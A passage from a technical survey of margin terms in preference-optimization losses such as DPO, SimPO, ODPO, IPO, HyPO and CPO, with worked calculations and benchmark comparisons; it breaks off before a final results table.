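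The error bound also depends on the shape of the loss. With a largest gap of 2 and a margin of 3, the bound after perfect training is still 43% for the logistic loss, compared with 12.5% for a cubic hinge, max(0, 1 − z)³. Mohri and Zhong tested this ordering on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons, with a margin of 1. Ranking accuracy reached 71.6% with the logistic loss, 94.5% with IPO's squared loss and 99.7% with the cubic hinge. People disagree about many such comparisons, so accuracy near 100% probably reflects how closely the model fitted its training pairs.

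Another of their tests fits the theory less well. They trained on 100 pairs of answers with the same meaning, which SA-DPO should not separate because it shrinks the margin for similar answers. But SA-DPO separated them more than plain DPO did, with a final gap of about 6.3 compared with about 1.7. The two losses are almost identical when the margin is near zero, so something else in the set-up probably caused the difference.

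The gains on held-out data are modest but consistent. With Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, accuracy on pairs with clearly different answers was 76.6% for DPO, 78.0% for SimPO and 79.0% for SA-DPO. With Qwen2.5-7B on another dataset, the figures were 77.4%, 78.7% and 79.8%. An automatic judge preferred SA-DPO's answer over DPO's in 58.5% of comparisons. SimPO also drops the reference model and normalizes for length, so its lead over DPO can't be attributed to the margin alone.

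### From ratings to offsets

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ambiguous pairs of answers from clear ones, using examples like advice on how to relieve stress at work. Readers could reasonably prefer either hiking at weekends or stretching during breaks, but the choice between a sensible answer and drinking more alcohol is easy.

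Llama 2's margins were based on how strongly annotators preferred one answer over the other. Annotators could mark the preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure).

ODPO brings the same idea to DPO. In their first experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. The example below uses made-up scores to show how the method would handle one pair of reviews.

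1. The starting model writes two continuations of a review, A and B.
2. A sentiment classifier scores them. A positive text scores 1 plus its probability of being positive, and a negative text scores 1 minus its probability of being negative. If the classifier is 95% sure that A is positive and 90% sure that B is negative, the scores are 1.95 and 0.10.
3. A has the higher score, so it becomes the chosen answer.
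4. The offset is the logarithm of the score difference, log 1.85, or 0.62.
5. The loss is −log σ(g − 0.62). At the start of training, when g is zero, it equals 1.05, compared with 0.69 in plain DPO, and the gradient weight is 0.65 instead of 0.50.

If both reviews are positive, with probabilities of 95% and 75%, the score difference is 0.20 and its logarithm is −1.61, so the offset shifts the loss to the left and the initial weight falls to 0.17. With this scoring rule, two reviews of the same sentiment never differ by more than 0.5, and two of opposite sentiment always differ by at least 1. The offset therefore adds at most 0.69 to the required gap for opposite sentiments and subtracts at least 0.69 for matching ones. Much of its effect here is to remove near-ties from training, although Amini and colleagues describe it as a lead that the chosen answer must have.

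They trained both methods with a range of β values and plotted the reward of the generated text against its KL divergence from the starting model. ODPO produced every point on the best trade-off curve with 5,000 pairs, 66% of the points with 7,500, and all of them with 10,000. In a second experiment, with the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, ODPO cut toxicity almost in half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came much closer to ODPO.

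The third experiment used human ratings of summaries on a seven-point scale, which are closer to ordinary preference data, and ODPO's advantage was smaller. GPT-4 compared the two methods' summaries on 100 prompts at five sampling temperatures. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% clearly differs from 50%.

In the film-review experiment, models trained with the logarithm of the score difference as the offset reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4. With the raw difference, they needed a divergence of around 1 for the same reward. The raw difference shifts every pair to the right, so it widens gaps that the logarithm would leave narrow.

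The logarithm also makes the margin behave much like a weight. If d is the score difference and g is the gap, the loss becomes log(1 + d·e^(−g)), which is almost exactly d times the plain DPO loss when g is large. Multiplying each pair's plain DPO loss by its score difference would therefore give nearly the same gradients late in training.

### Margins computed from the model's own gaps

Most preference datasets have no ratings, so several methods derive a margin from the model being trained. Sun and colleagues' γ-PO starts from a constant margin and adjusts it for each pair to minimize the loss, with a penalty for making the margins too unequal. Lowering a margin reduces the loss most when the model's gap is small or negative, so ambiguous pairs end up with smaller margins and clear pairs with larger ones. The aim is to limit the damage from mislabelled pairs, on the assumption that many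 of them have small gaps.

Sun and colleagues tested γ-PO on four models. As in the SimPO experiments, they built preference pairs from each model's own answers to UltraFeedback prompts. The results below are for γ-PO applied to SimPO. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates adjusted for answer length, and Arena-Hard is a benchmark of 500 user prompts.

| Model | Benchmark | SimPO | With γ-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
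| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 54.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 31.5% | 37.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 20.7% | 22.9% |

The adaptive margin may explain little of the largest gain in the table. Ordinary label smoothing, which treats every label as having the same small chance of being wrong, raised SimPO's Arena-Hard score with Llama 3 to 36.5%, though it lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score. A test with flipped labels also gives limited support to the explanation based on noise. If γ-PO worked mainly by resisting bad labels, its lead over SimPO should have grown as more labels were flipped. With Mistral, that lead, averaged over the benchmarks, was 2.1 points with the original labels, 1.4 with 10% flipped and 1.6 with 20% flipped.

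Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, make the opposite adjustment. Their method gives a pair no margin if its gap is above the average for the training batch, and a margin that grows exponentially as the gap falls below that average. For example, in a batch with an average gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, with β at 3 (near the best value in their tests), a pair with a gap of 2 gets no margin and a gradient weight of 0.12. A pair with a gap of 0.5 gets a margin of 4.9 and a weight of 0.99, and at a gap of −1 the margin is 22. In effect, the margin switches a pair's weight between low and high, much like RePO's 0-or-1 weights.

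AMaPO also beat SimPO on AlpacaEval 2. With the same adjustment for length, it raised the win rate from 22.0% to 26.4% with the base version of Llama 3 8B, and from 44.7% to 46.1% with the instruction-tuned version. The adaptive part of the margin seems to help the win rate only for the base version. When Deng and colleagues removed it, the win rate fell to 20.7% for the base version but rose to 47.2% for the instruction-tuned one. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell slightly for both versions.

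γ-PO gives the largest margins to the pairs with the widest gaps, while AMaPO gives them to the pairs with the narrowest gaps, and both reportedly improve on the same constant margin. Their margins therefore cannot both record how strongly people prefer an answer. Neither method uses outside information about preference strength to set the margin, so their gains must come from how they distribute training effort across pairs, or from tuning.

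### Reward models and ratings as outside evidence

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) brings in outside evidence. Its method, MADPO, first trains a reward model on the preference pairs, then uses that model's scores to reweight the DPO loss. Despite the name, MADPO adds nothing inside the sigmoid. If the reward model scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one by h, the pair's weight is σ(c·h)/σ(h), where c is above 1 when h is close to zero and below 1 when h is large.

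The method aims to stretch weak preferences and shrink strong ones, roughly the reverse of ODPO. Rho proves that, with noisy labels and an accurate reward model, the best gap is c·h, where h is the true gap. With c = 2, for example, a true gap of 0.5 becomes 1. The proof leaves out a safeguard in the method, which resets the weight to 1 when the reward model strongly contradicts the label. For strong preferences, this safeguard cancels nearly all the shrinking. With h = 8 and c = 0.5, the formula gives a best gap of 4, but the safeguard raises it to about 7.98.

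When each pair has only one label, the weight serves mainly to check that label against the reward model's scores. With c = 4, a pair gets a weight of 1.42 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 0.5 higher, and 0.32 if it scores the rejected answer 0.5 higher. The model in training therefore learns less from pairs whose labels conflict with those scores.

Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and had a language model compare the results on 1,000 held-out examples. MADPO's wins exceeded its losses by 31 to 35 percentage points against plain DPO, depending on the sampling temperature. Against β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch and uses no separate reward model, the lead was only 2 to 11 points. Rho also compared versions of the method with the starting model. Using only the part that handles weak preferences gave a lead of 80 to 83 points, compared with 48 to 52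 for the part that dampens strong ones and 42 to 45 for plain DPO. The reward model's disagreement changes the weight most for weak preferences, so correcting doubtful labels could account for much of the gain.

Ratings are another source of evidence, and there is a formal guarantee for using them. Viano and colleagues start from a known bound on DPO's error, which depends on R²·e^(4R)/N, where R is the largest possible reward and N is the number of pairs. Raising R from 1 to 3 multiplies the number of pairs needed for the same bound by about 27,000. One reason is that when one answer nearly always wins, the labels contain little information about the distance between the two answers, which ratings can supply directly.

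With ratings, the average squared error of the rating differences replaces the DPO term in the bound whenever that error is smaller, so inaccurate ratings do not worsen the bound. The guarantee requires the developer to set β₁, a measure of distrust in the ratings, to β times the ratio of the rating error to DPO's error, but nobody knows either error in practice. The guarantee also requires training pairs that cover the answers a candidate model might favour, and a search limited to models whose gaps, after subtracting the rating term, stay within the range of possible rewards.

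The choice of β₁ matters when some ratings are wrong. Viano and colleagues swapped the two scores in 10% or 30% of the pairs used to train Llama 3.1 8B. Performance fell quickly with β₁ = 1/40, which places high trust in the ratings, but hardly changed with β₁ = 1/10.

In the main comparison, they trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested each on two benchmarks. The rating-based method beat DPO in all six tests, ranking first in three and second or third in the others. Both β and β₁ were 0.1, the case described earlier in which accurate ratings have the same effect as halving β. Plain DPO also used β = 0.1, so part of the advantage may come from weaker regularization. A run of plain DPO with β = 0.05 would help separate the two explanations.

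### Is it the margin or the information?

If the information is what matters, other ways of using it should work about as well as an offset. Viano and colleagues' second method, ML-RDPO, provides one test. It leaves the DPO loss unshifted and adds a separate term, the squared difference between the model's gap and the rating gap. Averaged over the three models, it came second only to the version with the offset, and it was the best method for two of the three models on AlpacaEval. It still beat DPO when half the pairs had no rating. The methods that used only rankings or only ratings did less well, which suggests the two kinds of evidence complement each other.

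Chittepu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, using Llama 3.2 3B and UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by language models. One version used the score difference between two answers as a margin, another used it to weight a loss with no margin, and a third used a constant margin of 1.

Chittepu and colleagues' own method, DPO-PoP, needs no scores during training. An annotator compares two preference pairs and judges in which pair the preferred answer wins by more. The model's current gap on the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger pair. If the gap on the weaker pair is 0.8, the loss on the stronger one shifts right by 0.8. To keep training stable, they limit the margin to a fixed range and compute it with a slowly updated copy of the model.

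The win rates in the table compare each version's answers with those of plain DPO, as judged by a larger reward model. Ranking accuracy is the share of test pairs that a model's implicit reward orders correctly. For the full dataset, the judgements for DPO-PoP came from the scores, and for the smaller one they came from GPT-4.1.

| Method | Win rate, full data | Win rate, 5,000 pairs | Ranking accuracy, full data | Ranking accuracy, 5,000 pairs |
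|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | – | – | 71.2% | 62.8% |
| Constant margin of 1 | 54.9% | 53.1% | 71.2% | 61.5% |
| Score difference as weight | 53.7% | 50.7% | 72.1% | 64.0% |
| Score difference as margin | 61.3% | 56.9% | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| DPO-PoP, random pairs | 62.4% | 62.2% | 71.1% | 63.0% |

The ranking results count against the classification argument. A constant margin left ranking accuracy unchanged on the full data and lowered it on the smaller set. On the smaller set, the model trained with a score-based margin also ranked pairs less accurately than the one trained with plain DPO, even though its answers won more often. Something other than a better ability to rank unseen pairs therefore improved the generated text.

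Margins based on scores beat the constant margin by 6.4 points in win rate on the full data, which supports the idea that preference strength is useful. The comparison would be cleaner if the constant had matched the average score difference, because a larger margin by itself moves the model further from its reference.

The table is weak evidence that an offset uses the scores better than a weight does, because the two versions apply the scores with very different strength. Once gaps are large, a margin of d multiplies the loss by about e^d, while the weight multiplies it by d. For a score difference of 3, the factors are about 20 and 3. Weighting the loss by e^d would make the comparison fairer. With ODPO's logarithmic offset, the factor is d in both cases, so the choice between margin and weight matters only early in training.

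Chittepu and colleagues also replaced the comparisons between pairs with random ones, which kept the form of the margin but removed its information. Win rates fell for both versions of DPO-PoP that they tested, so the improvement in generated text had depended at least partly on real information about preference strength. The version that deliberately gives weak preferences equal representation had reached a ranking accuracy of 80% on the full data. Its accuracy rose slightly with random comparisons, so the original gain in accuracy probably came from the choice of pairs.

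For reward models, the evidence for an offset is weaker. Chittepu and colleagues report that Llama 2's margin could raise the accuracy of the helpfulness reward model, especially when the two answers were easy to tell apart. They also report that the weighted loss was better than Llama 2's margin for training reward models in the work that introduced the weighted loss. The table agrees, since the weight gave the best ranking accuracy of the three score-based or constant versions in both settings.

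Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3, which Lambert attributes to diminishing gains at larger scale. This view would predict that if labels are noisy, because preference strength can then be inferred from enough labels without a separate grade. Results from DPO experiments are mixed on whether the benefit shrinks with more data. Amini and colleagues found the clearest advantage with their smaller datasets. For Chittepu and colleagues' score-based margin, the length-adjusted gain over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 was 2.7 points with 5,000 pairs and 0.7 with the full dataset, but the win rate in the table was higher with the full dataset. More pairs need not reveal preference strength when each pair still has only one label, particularly if a single model labels them all consistently.

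## The view that a margin stands in for a reference model

Plain DPO already has a margin that varies from pair to pair, and it comes from the reference model rather than from ratings. Let d be the model's log ratio on a pair, log π(y_w) − log π(y_l), and let d_ref be the reference model's log ratio on the same pair. The DPO loss is then

−log σ(βd − βd_ref).

The term βd_ref acts as a margin on the model's own log ratio. The margin is positive when the reference model favours the chosen answer, and the model then has to favour that answer even more. When the reference model favours the rejected answer, the margin is negative, so DPO's loss can fall while the model still ranks the pair wrongly. This margin is answer-tied, and the number attached to each answer is β log π_ref.

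Some researchers therefore treat other margins as implicit reference models. On this view, SimPO replaced the reference model with a simpler one, and its constant γ regularizes training by limiting how far the model moves. That would make γ conservative, though it still wouldn't penalize uncertainty.

### Which pairs produce learning

The computer scientist Kyunghyun Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, studies the reference margin by replacing the logistic loss with a hinge. He also gives the reference model its own scale factor, written here as κ:

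max(0, κd_ref − βd).

The extra factor κ helps because adjusting it corrects for how sharp the reference model's preferences are. Two reference models can rank all answers identically and still differ in sharpness. If one model's probabilities are proportional to the square of the other's, its log ratios are twice as large, and so are DPO's margins.

The hinge loss falls to zero when d reaches (κ/β)d_ref. The table shows the case where β = 1 and training starts from the reference model.

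| Reference scale κ | Reference wrong, d_ref = −3 | Reference right, d_ref = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | learns until d = 0 | no learning |
| 1 | no learning | no learning |
| 2 | no learning | learns until d = 6 |

When κ = 0, the model learns only from pairs it ranks wrongly, whereas a large κ makes it learn only from pairs it already ranks correctly, by widening their gaps. Cho argues that the model has less to learn from these correctly ranked pairs, so it stays near its starting point. He calls this a "weird way to regularize" because it limits the model's movement by ignoring its mistakes. A more explicit method would be mixout, which randomly resets some weights to their starting values during training. He suspects that DPO's success comes more from luck, tuning and early stopping than from its derivation.

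Only part of this analysis carries over to DPO. DPO sets κ equal to β, as in the middle row, where the hinge produces no learning. DPO's loss starts at 0.69, not close to zero as Cho infers, and every pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.5, whether or not the reference model ranks it correctly. With the logistic loss, pairs that the reference model ranks correctly start with more weight than the others only if κ exceeds β. For example, with β = 0.1, κ = 0.2 and reference log ratios of 30 and −30, the initial weights are 0.95 for the correct pair and 0.05 for the incorrect one.

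His point about the reference model's mistakes does apply to DPO. Its gradient weight falls as soon as the model improves on the reference, even if the model still ranks the two responses wrongly.

### Is SimPO's constant a uniform reference model?

Cho noticed that SimPO amounts to setting κ to zero and adding a constant margin. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present a theorem in *AlphaDPO* that SimPO is DPO with a uniform reference model. Replacing π_ref with a uniform distribution U turns the margin into β(log U(y_w) − log U(y_l)), which they identify with SimPO's constant γ.

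That expression does not produce a positive constant. If U gives every answer the same probability, the difference is zero. If U picks each token at random from a vocabulary of V tokens, an answer of n tokens has a log probability of −n log V, so the margin depends on the difference in length between the two answers. With V = 128,000 and β = 0.1, a chosen answer that is ten tokens longer than the rejected one gets a margin of −11.8. SimPO divides each log probability by length, which gives −log V for both answers and makes the margin zero again.

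For a margin to stand in for a different fixed reference model, that model would have to favour the chosen answer by the same amount in every pair. In the RePO experiments, SimPO's margin was equivalent to 0.3 per token, so for two answers of 200 tokens each, the reference model would have to make the chosen one e^60 times as likely as the rejected one. If two annotators disagree about a pair, the model would have to favour each answer over the other, which is impossible. Consistent labels can also rule out such a model, because log ratios add up. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, the first two labels make the log ratio of A over C twice the constant, but the third requires it to equal the constant.

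When each prompt has only one labelled pair, a suitable distribution exists, but it would have to encode the labels, so it would be neither uniform nor available before annotation.

Wu and colleagues argue that a uniform distribution would treat winners and losers differently because a reward model picks them, which gives the two different selection probabilities even if they were equally likely to begin with. But DPO's derivation uses the probability that the reference model writes an answer, not the probability that the answer wins. No fixed reference model can supply a number that depends on which answer was labeled the winner.

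A weaker version of the claim is true. Without γ and length normalization, SimPO's loss is exactly DPO's loss with a reference model that gives every answer the same probability. The trained model's KL divergence from such a reference is a constant minus the trained model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability. The underlying objective therefore rewards varied output instead of closeness to the starting model. This explains the effect of removing the reference model, but not the effect of SimPO's margin, which is a separate addition.

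Wu and colleagues' AlphaDPO replaces the constant with γ + αM*, where M* is DPO's reward gap on the pair, standardized by subtracting the average gap over the training data and dividing by the standard deviation. With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a pair whose gap is two standard deviations above average gets a margin of 0.7, and a pair two standard deviations below average gets 0.3. The gradient calculation treats the margin as fixed. Like γ-PO, AlphaDPO gives the largest margins to the pairs with the widest gaps.

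Wu and colleagues describe this margin as coming from an implicit reference model proportional to (π/π_ref)^α. The starting model is in the denominator, so for a given log ratio d, a starting model that favours the chosen answer lowers AlphaDPO's margin, whereas it raises DPO's. Before standardization, and leaving out γ, setting α to 1 cancels the model's own log ratio and leaves βd_ref inside the sigmoid. This differs from DPO's βd − βd_ref, although Wu and colleagues describe α = 1 as matching DPO.

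They also argue that the margin controls the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. To show this, they approximate the divergence along each answer with a single log ratio, log(π_ref(y)/π(y)). A KL divergence is never negative, but this log ratio is negative for every answer that training has made more likely, so the approximation supports the claim only weakly.

AlphaDPO outperformed both DPO and SimPO with Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and reached a length-adjusted win rate of 58.7% on AlpacaEval 2. AlphaDPO reduces to SimPO when α = 0, so the comparison between them supports varying the margin from pair to pair, but it does not test whether the margin works like a reference model.

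### IPO's target gap and the shape of the loss

IPO fits the regularization view much better. Its loss is

(d − d_ref − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ sets the strength of the regularization. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so training aims to multiply the reference model's odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by e^5, or about 150. A larger τ lowers the target and keeps the model closer to the reference. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write the same loss, up to a constant factor, as (β(d − d_ref) − 1)². The target is then 1/β, so their β corresponds to 2τ.

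The squared loss increases as the gap rises above the target, so with a target of 5 it shrinks a gap of 8 as strongly as it widens a gap of 2. A sigmoid shifted right by 5 still widens a gap of 8, with a weight of 0.05.

The two losses differ most when annotators all agree. If a share p of them chooses answer A, the squared loss is lowest at a gap of (2p − 1)/(2τ). With τ = 0.1, this is 2.5 at 75% agreement, 4.5 at 95% and 5 at 100%. The best gap for DPO instead grows without limit as agreement approaches 100%. The general reason, according to Tang and colleagues, is that minimizing the squared loss recovers an answer's average win rate against the other answers in the data, which cannot exceed 1, while minimizing the logistic loss recovers a Bradley–Terry reward, which has no upper limit.

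They place DPO, IPO and the hinge part of SLiC in one family, called GPO, of losses of the form f(β(d − d_ref)). The function f must be convex and slope downward at zero. When the model is close to the reference, a smooth loss of this kind behaves like the sum of two terms:

- a reward for widening the gap, proportional to the slope of f at zero;
- a penalty on the squared gap, proportional to the curvature of f at zero.

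The strength of the regularization is β times the ratio of the loss's curvature to its slope. This ratio is 1/2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss, so near the start of training DPO needs twice the β to regularize as strongly as IPO.

Adding a constant shift m to DPO gives another member of this family, with a ratio of σ(−m). The ratio is 0.50 with no shift, 0.27 with m = 1 and 0.73 with m = −1. Near the reference model, setting m = 1 weakens the regularization about as much as nearly halving β. This agrees with the earlier calculation for noisy labels but is the opposite of what the regularization view predicts for a constant margin.

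As training moves the model further from its starting point, the way the loss treats gaps that are already wide matters more. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with three answers, A, B and C, a uniform reference model, and labels that always rank A over B and B over C. DPO pushes the probability of A towards 1 at any value of β. Training with the squared loss and a target of 1 settles at probabilities of about 56% for A, 29% for B and 15% for C.

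In their main experiment, Tang and colleagues trained summarization models with six losses and a range of β values, and judged them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. With every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point, and the curves had similar shapes and peaks. The two squared losses, one of which ignores overshooting, did best with β near 1, and most of the others with β near 10. In a second comparison, PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries, and the losses again performed about equally once β was tuned. Tang and colleagues did not test a shifted sigmoid, but their results suggest that adding a constant margin to DPO would mainly change which β works best.

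Even a true target gap only indirectly limits how far the model moves from its reference, because the squared penalty applies to answers in the dataset, while the KL divergence depends on answers the model writes. In the runs with the squared loss, the two measures rose together when β was large, but the relationship weakened when β was small and the model moved further. The choice of pairs also affects this distance. In the translation experiments, adding near-ties to the data was enough to keep plain DPO closer to its reference model.

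### When the reference model ranks a pair wrongly

Two papers from 2026 argue that the reference margin is harmful on pairs the reference model gets wrong, and both change the margin on those pairs. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* that the reference model got about 45% of the UltraFeedback training pairs wrong (a negative d_ref), even when it was a Llama 3 8B model already trained with SimPO. The log ratios cover whole answers, so a reference model can assign a higher probability to a rejected answer just because it is shorter.

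Yuan and colleagues call the resulting problem premature satisfaction. Suppose β is 1, d_ref is −3 and training has raised d to −1. The model still favours the rejected answer, but DPO's reward gap is already 2 and the gradient weight has fallen to 0.12. Without a reference model, the weight would be 0.73.

Their method, HyPO, replaces d_ref with max(0, d_ref). This changes nothing on pairs the reference model ranks correctly. On the others, the negative margin becomes zero, which shifts DPO's loss to the right by β times the size of the reference model's error.

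This can change which answer the model prefers. Suppose 75% of annotators choose A, but the reference model favours B, with a margin of −2 when A is the chosen answer. Under DPO, the model's scaled log ratio βd for A over B settles at 1.10 − 2 = −0.90, so the model still favours B. Under HyPO it settles at 0.78, in favour of A. DPO's result is consistent with its objective, because the KL penalty is meant to preserve some of the reference model's preferences. HyPO gives up part of that protection, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may amplify noise when the reference model is right and the label is wrong.

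In a comparison that changed only this part of the loss, the model gave the chosen answer the higher probability on 55.9% of evaluation pairs with DPO and 60.4% with HyPO. HyPO's answers won 55.9% of direct comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.

The main experiments also used a reference model trained with SimPO and a constant margin of 10 on the log ratio. At the β values searched, 0.01 and 0.1, that margin shifts the sigmoid's input by 0.1 or 1. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

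| Model | DPO | SimPO | HyPO with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 22.6% | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 35.1% | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 24.3% | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 40.9% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

Averaged over the two Llama models and over adjusted and raw win rates, the full method beat DPO by 8.9 points. Removing both additions lowered the win rate by 4.2 points, so the change to the reference margin accounts for about half of the lead. The constant margin added 1.5 points with the improved reference model but only 0.1 with the ordinary one.

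Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from the same problem in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. At the RLHF optimum, the model's log ratio is d_ref + (r_w − r_l)/β, where r_w and r_l are the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. With β = 0.1 and a reward difference of 1, the optimum still favours the rejected answer if d_ref is below −10. They report that the optimum favours the rejected answer in 45.5% of pairs for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The average reward difference was only 0.02, which under Bradley–Terry would mean the better answer wins 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores are probably on the wrong scale. But d_ref had a standard deviation of 47, so the optimum would still favour the rejected answer in many pairs even if the reward differences were much larger.

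Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF share an objective only if every pair passes the test, but their proof mixes two assumptions. One direction assumes noisy Bradley–Terry labels, for which DPO reaches the RLHF optimum. The other assumes a single certain label, for which DPO widens the gap forever. Both results hold regardless of d_ref. The test therefore determines whether the RLHF optimum ranks the pair correctly, not whether the methods agree, and Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF itself can favour the rejected answer.

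To prevent this, they add γ times the average log ratio d to the RLHF objective, which rewards the model directly for favouring chosen answers. A small increase in a probability π raises log π by 1/π times as much, so inverse probabilities appear in the solution. Replacing the unknown optimal model with the reference model gives the loss of their method, constrained preference optimization (CPO):

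−log σ(g − m), with m = γ(1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l)).

The margin is always positive and stays the same if the label flips, so it shifts the loss to the right whichever answer is labeled as preferred. The margin is larger when the reference model assigns a low probability to either answer.

The formula fails for text of ordinary length if applied literally. A 200-token answer with an average log probability of −1 per token has a probability of about 10^−87. With γ = 0.25, the margin would be around 10^86 and every pair would have a gradient weight of 1. Yang and colleagues offer a simplified version with one constant margin for all pairs, estimated from the average of the inverse probabilities. That average is also far too large, so in practice a developer has to tune the constant. CPO then reduces to DPO with a constant right shift.

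The paper does not explain how the experiments scaled the margin. They must have rescaled it somehow, because raising γ from 0.10 to 0.25 increased the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.5% to 34.0%. With the literal formula, both settings would give every pair the same weight.

A second version, E-CPOC, avoids inverse probabilities. It requires d to be at least γ on every pair, which no model can satisfy if annotators disagree about the pair. The resulting margin, added to DPO's own, is

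(β/τ) log(1 + exp(τ(γ − d_ref))),

where τ now controls how sharply the constraint applies. For large τ, the combined margin is β·max(d_ref, γ). HyPO uses exactly this margin when its threshold is γ instead of zero, and the smoothed forms of the two methods are also identical. Yang and colleagues did not test E-CPOC, but they did test DPO with negative values of d_ref set to zero, which is HyPO without its two additions. It reached 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 34.0% for CPO. They give no DPO score with the same judge and the same reference model, so the result does not show whether this change helped or hurt.

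CPO's lead was small in the main comparison, which used an earlier judge. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6%, compared with 25.9% for SimPO and 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, CPO scored 32.6% and SimPO 30.0%, with overlapping 90% intervals. Yuan and colleagues used the same starting model and judge but different preference data, and SimPO reached 46.0% on AlpacaEval 2 in their experiments, so the baselines in the CPO comparison may have been weak.

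CPO's advantage was much larger when the reference model was deliberately bad. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the rejected answers from part of the dataset, then used that model as both the starting point and the reference for training on the remaining pairs.

| Data used to spoil the reference | Pairs with negative d_ref | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | CPO, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
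| 20% | 53.2% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.9% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.1% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

A right shift helps here by letting the model move further from a poor reference, which is the opposite of standing in for a reference model. Lowering β in plain DPO would also let the model move further, but Yang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

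## The view that a margin is hidden pessimism

A fixed dataset provides much better evidence about some answers than others. One answer may resemble thousands in the data, while another may have been labelled good because of a single lucky comparison. Offline training adds no new labels that could correct the lucky one, so it makes sense to require strong evidence before moving the model towards any answer. A margin looks like such a requirement because the loss stays high until the chosen answer has a clear lead over the rejected one.

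Two other facts fit this reading. Under the Rao–Kupper model, σ(g − m) is the probability of winning by more than m, a stricter standard than winning at all. Margin losses also do well on fixed data, where pessimism should help most. For example, SimPO beat plain DPO in most of the comparisons described so far.

But a margin trains the model toward a wider gap without requiring more evidence from the data, even when a pair has only one label. If annotators disagree, a constant right shift makes the model overstate the majority's preference, so a majority that arose by chance moves the model further than it would under plain DPO. Some margins might still be pessimistic, and we can check by deriving the offset that pessimism implies.

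### The offset that pessimism implies

The standard pessimistic estimate, called a lower confidence bound, is the estimated reward r(y) minus a penalty u(y) for uncertainty. Houliston and colleagues put this estimate into the objective that DPO shares with RLHF. The best model is then

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − u(y))/β) / Z,

so an uncertain answer gets less probability than an equally good answer with a more certain reward. By the algebra given earlier for any penalty on individual answers, the loss on a pair is −log σ(g + u_w − u_l).

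Suppose 75% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and A is more uncertain, with a penalty of 1.5 against 0.5 for B. When A is the chosen answer, the offset is +1, a left shift, and the pair's gradient weight at a gap of zero falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If the penalties are swapped, the offset is −1, a right shift, and the weight rises to 0.73. The table gives the gap between A and B at which training settles.

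| | Plain DPO | Pessimistic loss | Constant margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is more uncertain | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.78 |
| B is more uncertain | 1.10 | 2.10 | 1.78 |

The constant margin moves the gap in the pessimistic direction only in the second row. In the first row, it pushes the model towards the poorly measured answer harder than plain DPO does.

A constant right shift would approximate the average pessimistic offset if rejected answers were usually the less certain ones. That could be true of a dataset whose rejected answers come from many weak models. It's less plausible for the pairs in the SimPO experiments, where one model wrote all five candidate answers and a scoring model picked the best and the worst. The highest of five noisy scores is likely to be too high and the lowest too low, so the true difference is probably smaller than the difference in scores, and correcting for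 that would shift the loss to the left.

### When the uncertainties cancel

If A and B both have a penalty of 1.5, the offset is zero and the loss is plain DPO. This is correct for the pair, because equal penalties leave the ratio of the two probabilities unchanged. But by the formula for the best model, both answers should also become less likely relative to a better-measured answer C. If β = 0.5 and C has no penalty, the probability of each relative to C should fall by a factor of e^3, or about 20. Training on the pair A and B can't produce that reduction unless other pairs connect them to C.

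Houliston and colleagues responded by multiplying each reward by e^(−u/τ), where a smaller τ makes the penalty stronger. In the resulting loss, each answer's implicit reward has its own factor:

−log σ(e^(u_w/τ) · reward_w − e^(u_l/τ) · reward_l).

Equal uncertainties now change the best gap, which falls from 1.10 to 0.85 at 75% agreement if both factors are 1.3. The derivation is looser than the one above because Z no longer cancels and Houliston and colleagues drop it by assuming it is close to 1. Multiplication also shrinks negative rewards towards zero, which raises the value of an uncertain answer that looks bad. The method therefore pulls uncertain answers back towards their probability under the reference model. This is pessimistic only for answers that look better than average.

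Their experiment, from October 2024, used GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model that was already small and old. They trained five reward models on different 90% samples of HH-RLHF, used the disagreement between them as the uncertainty, and measured success by the average of the five scores. The ranges below cover three penalty strengths.

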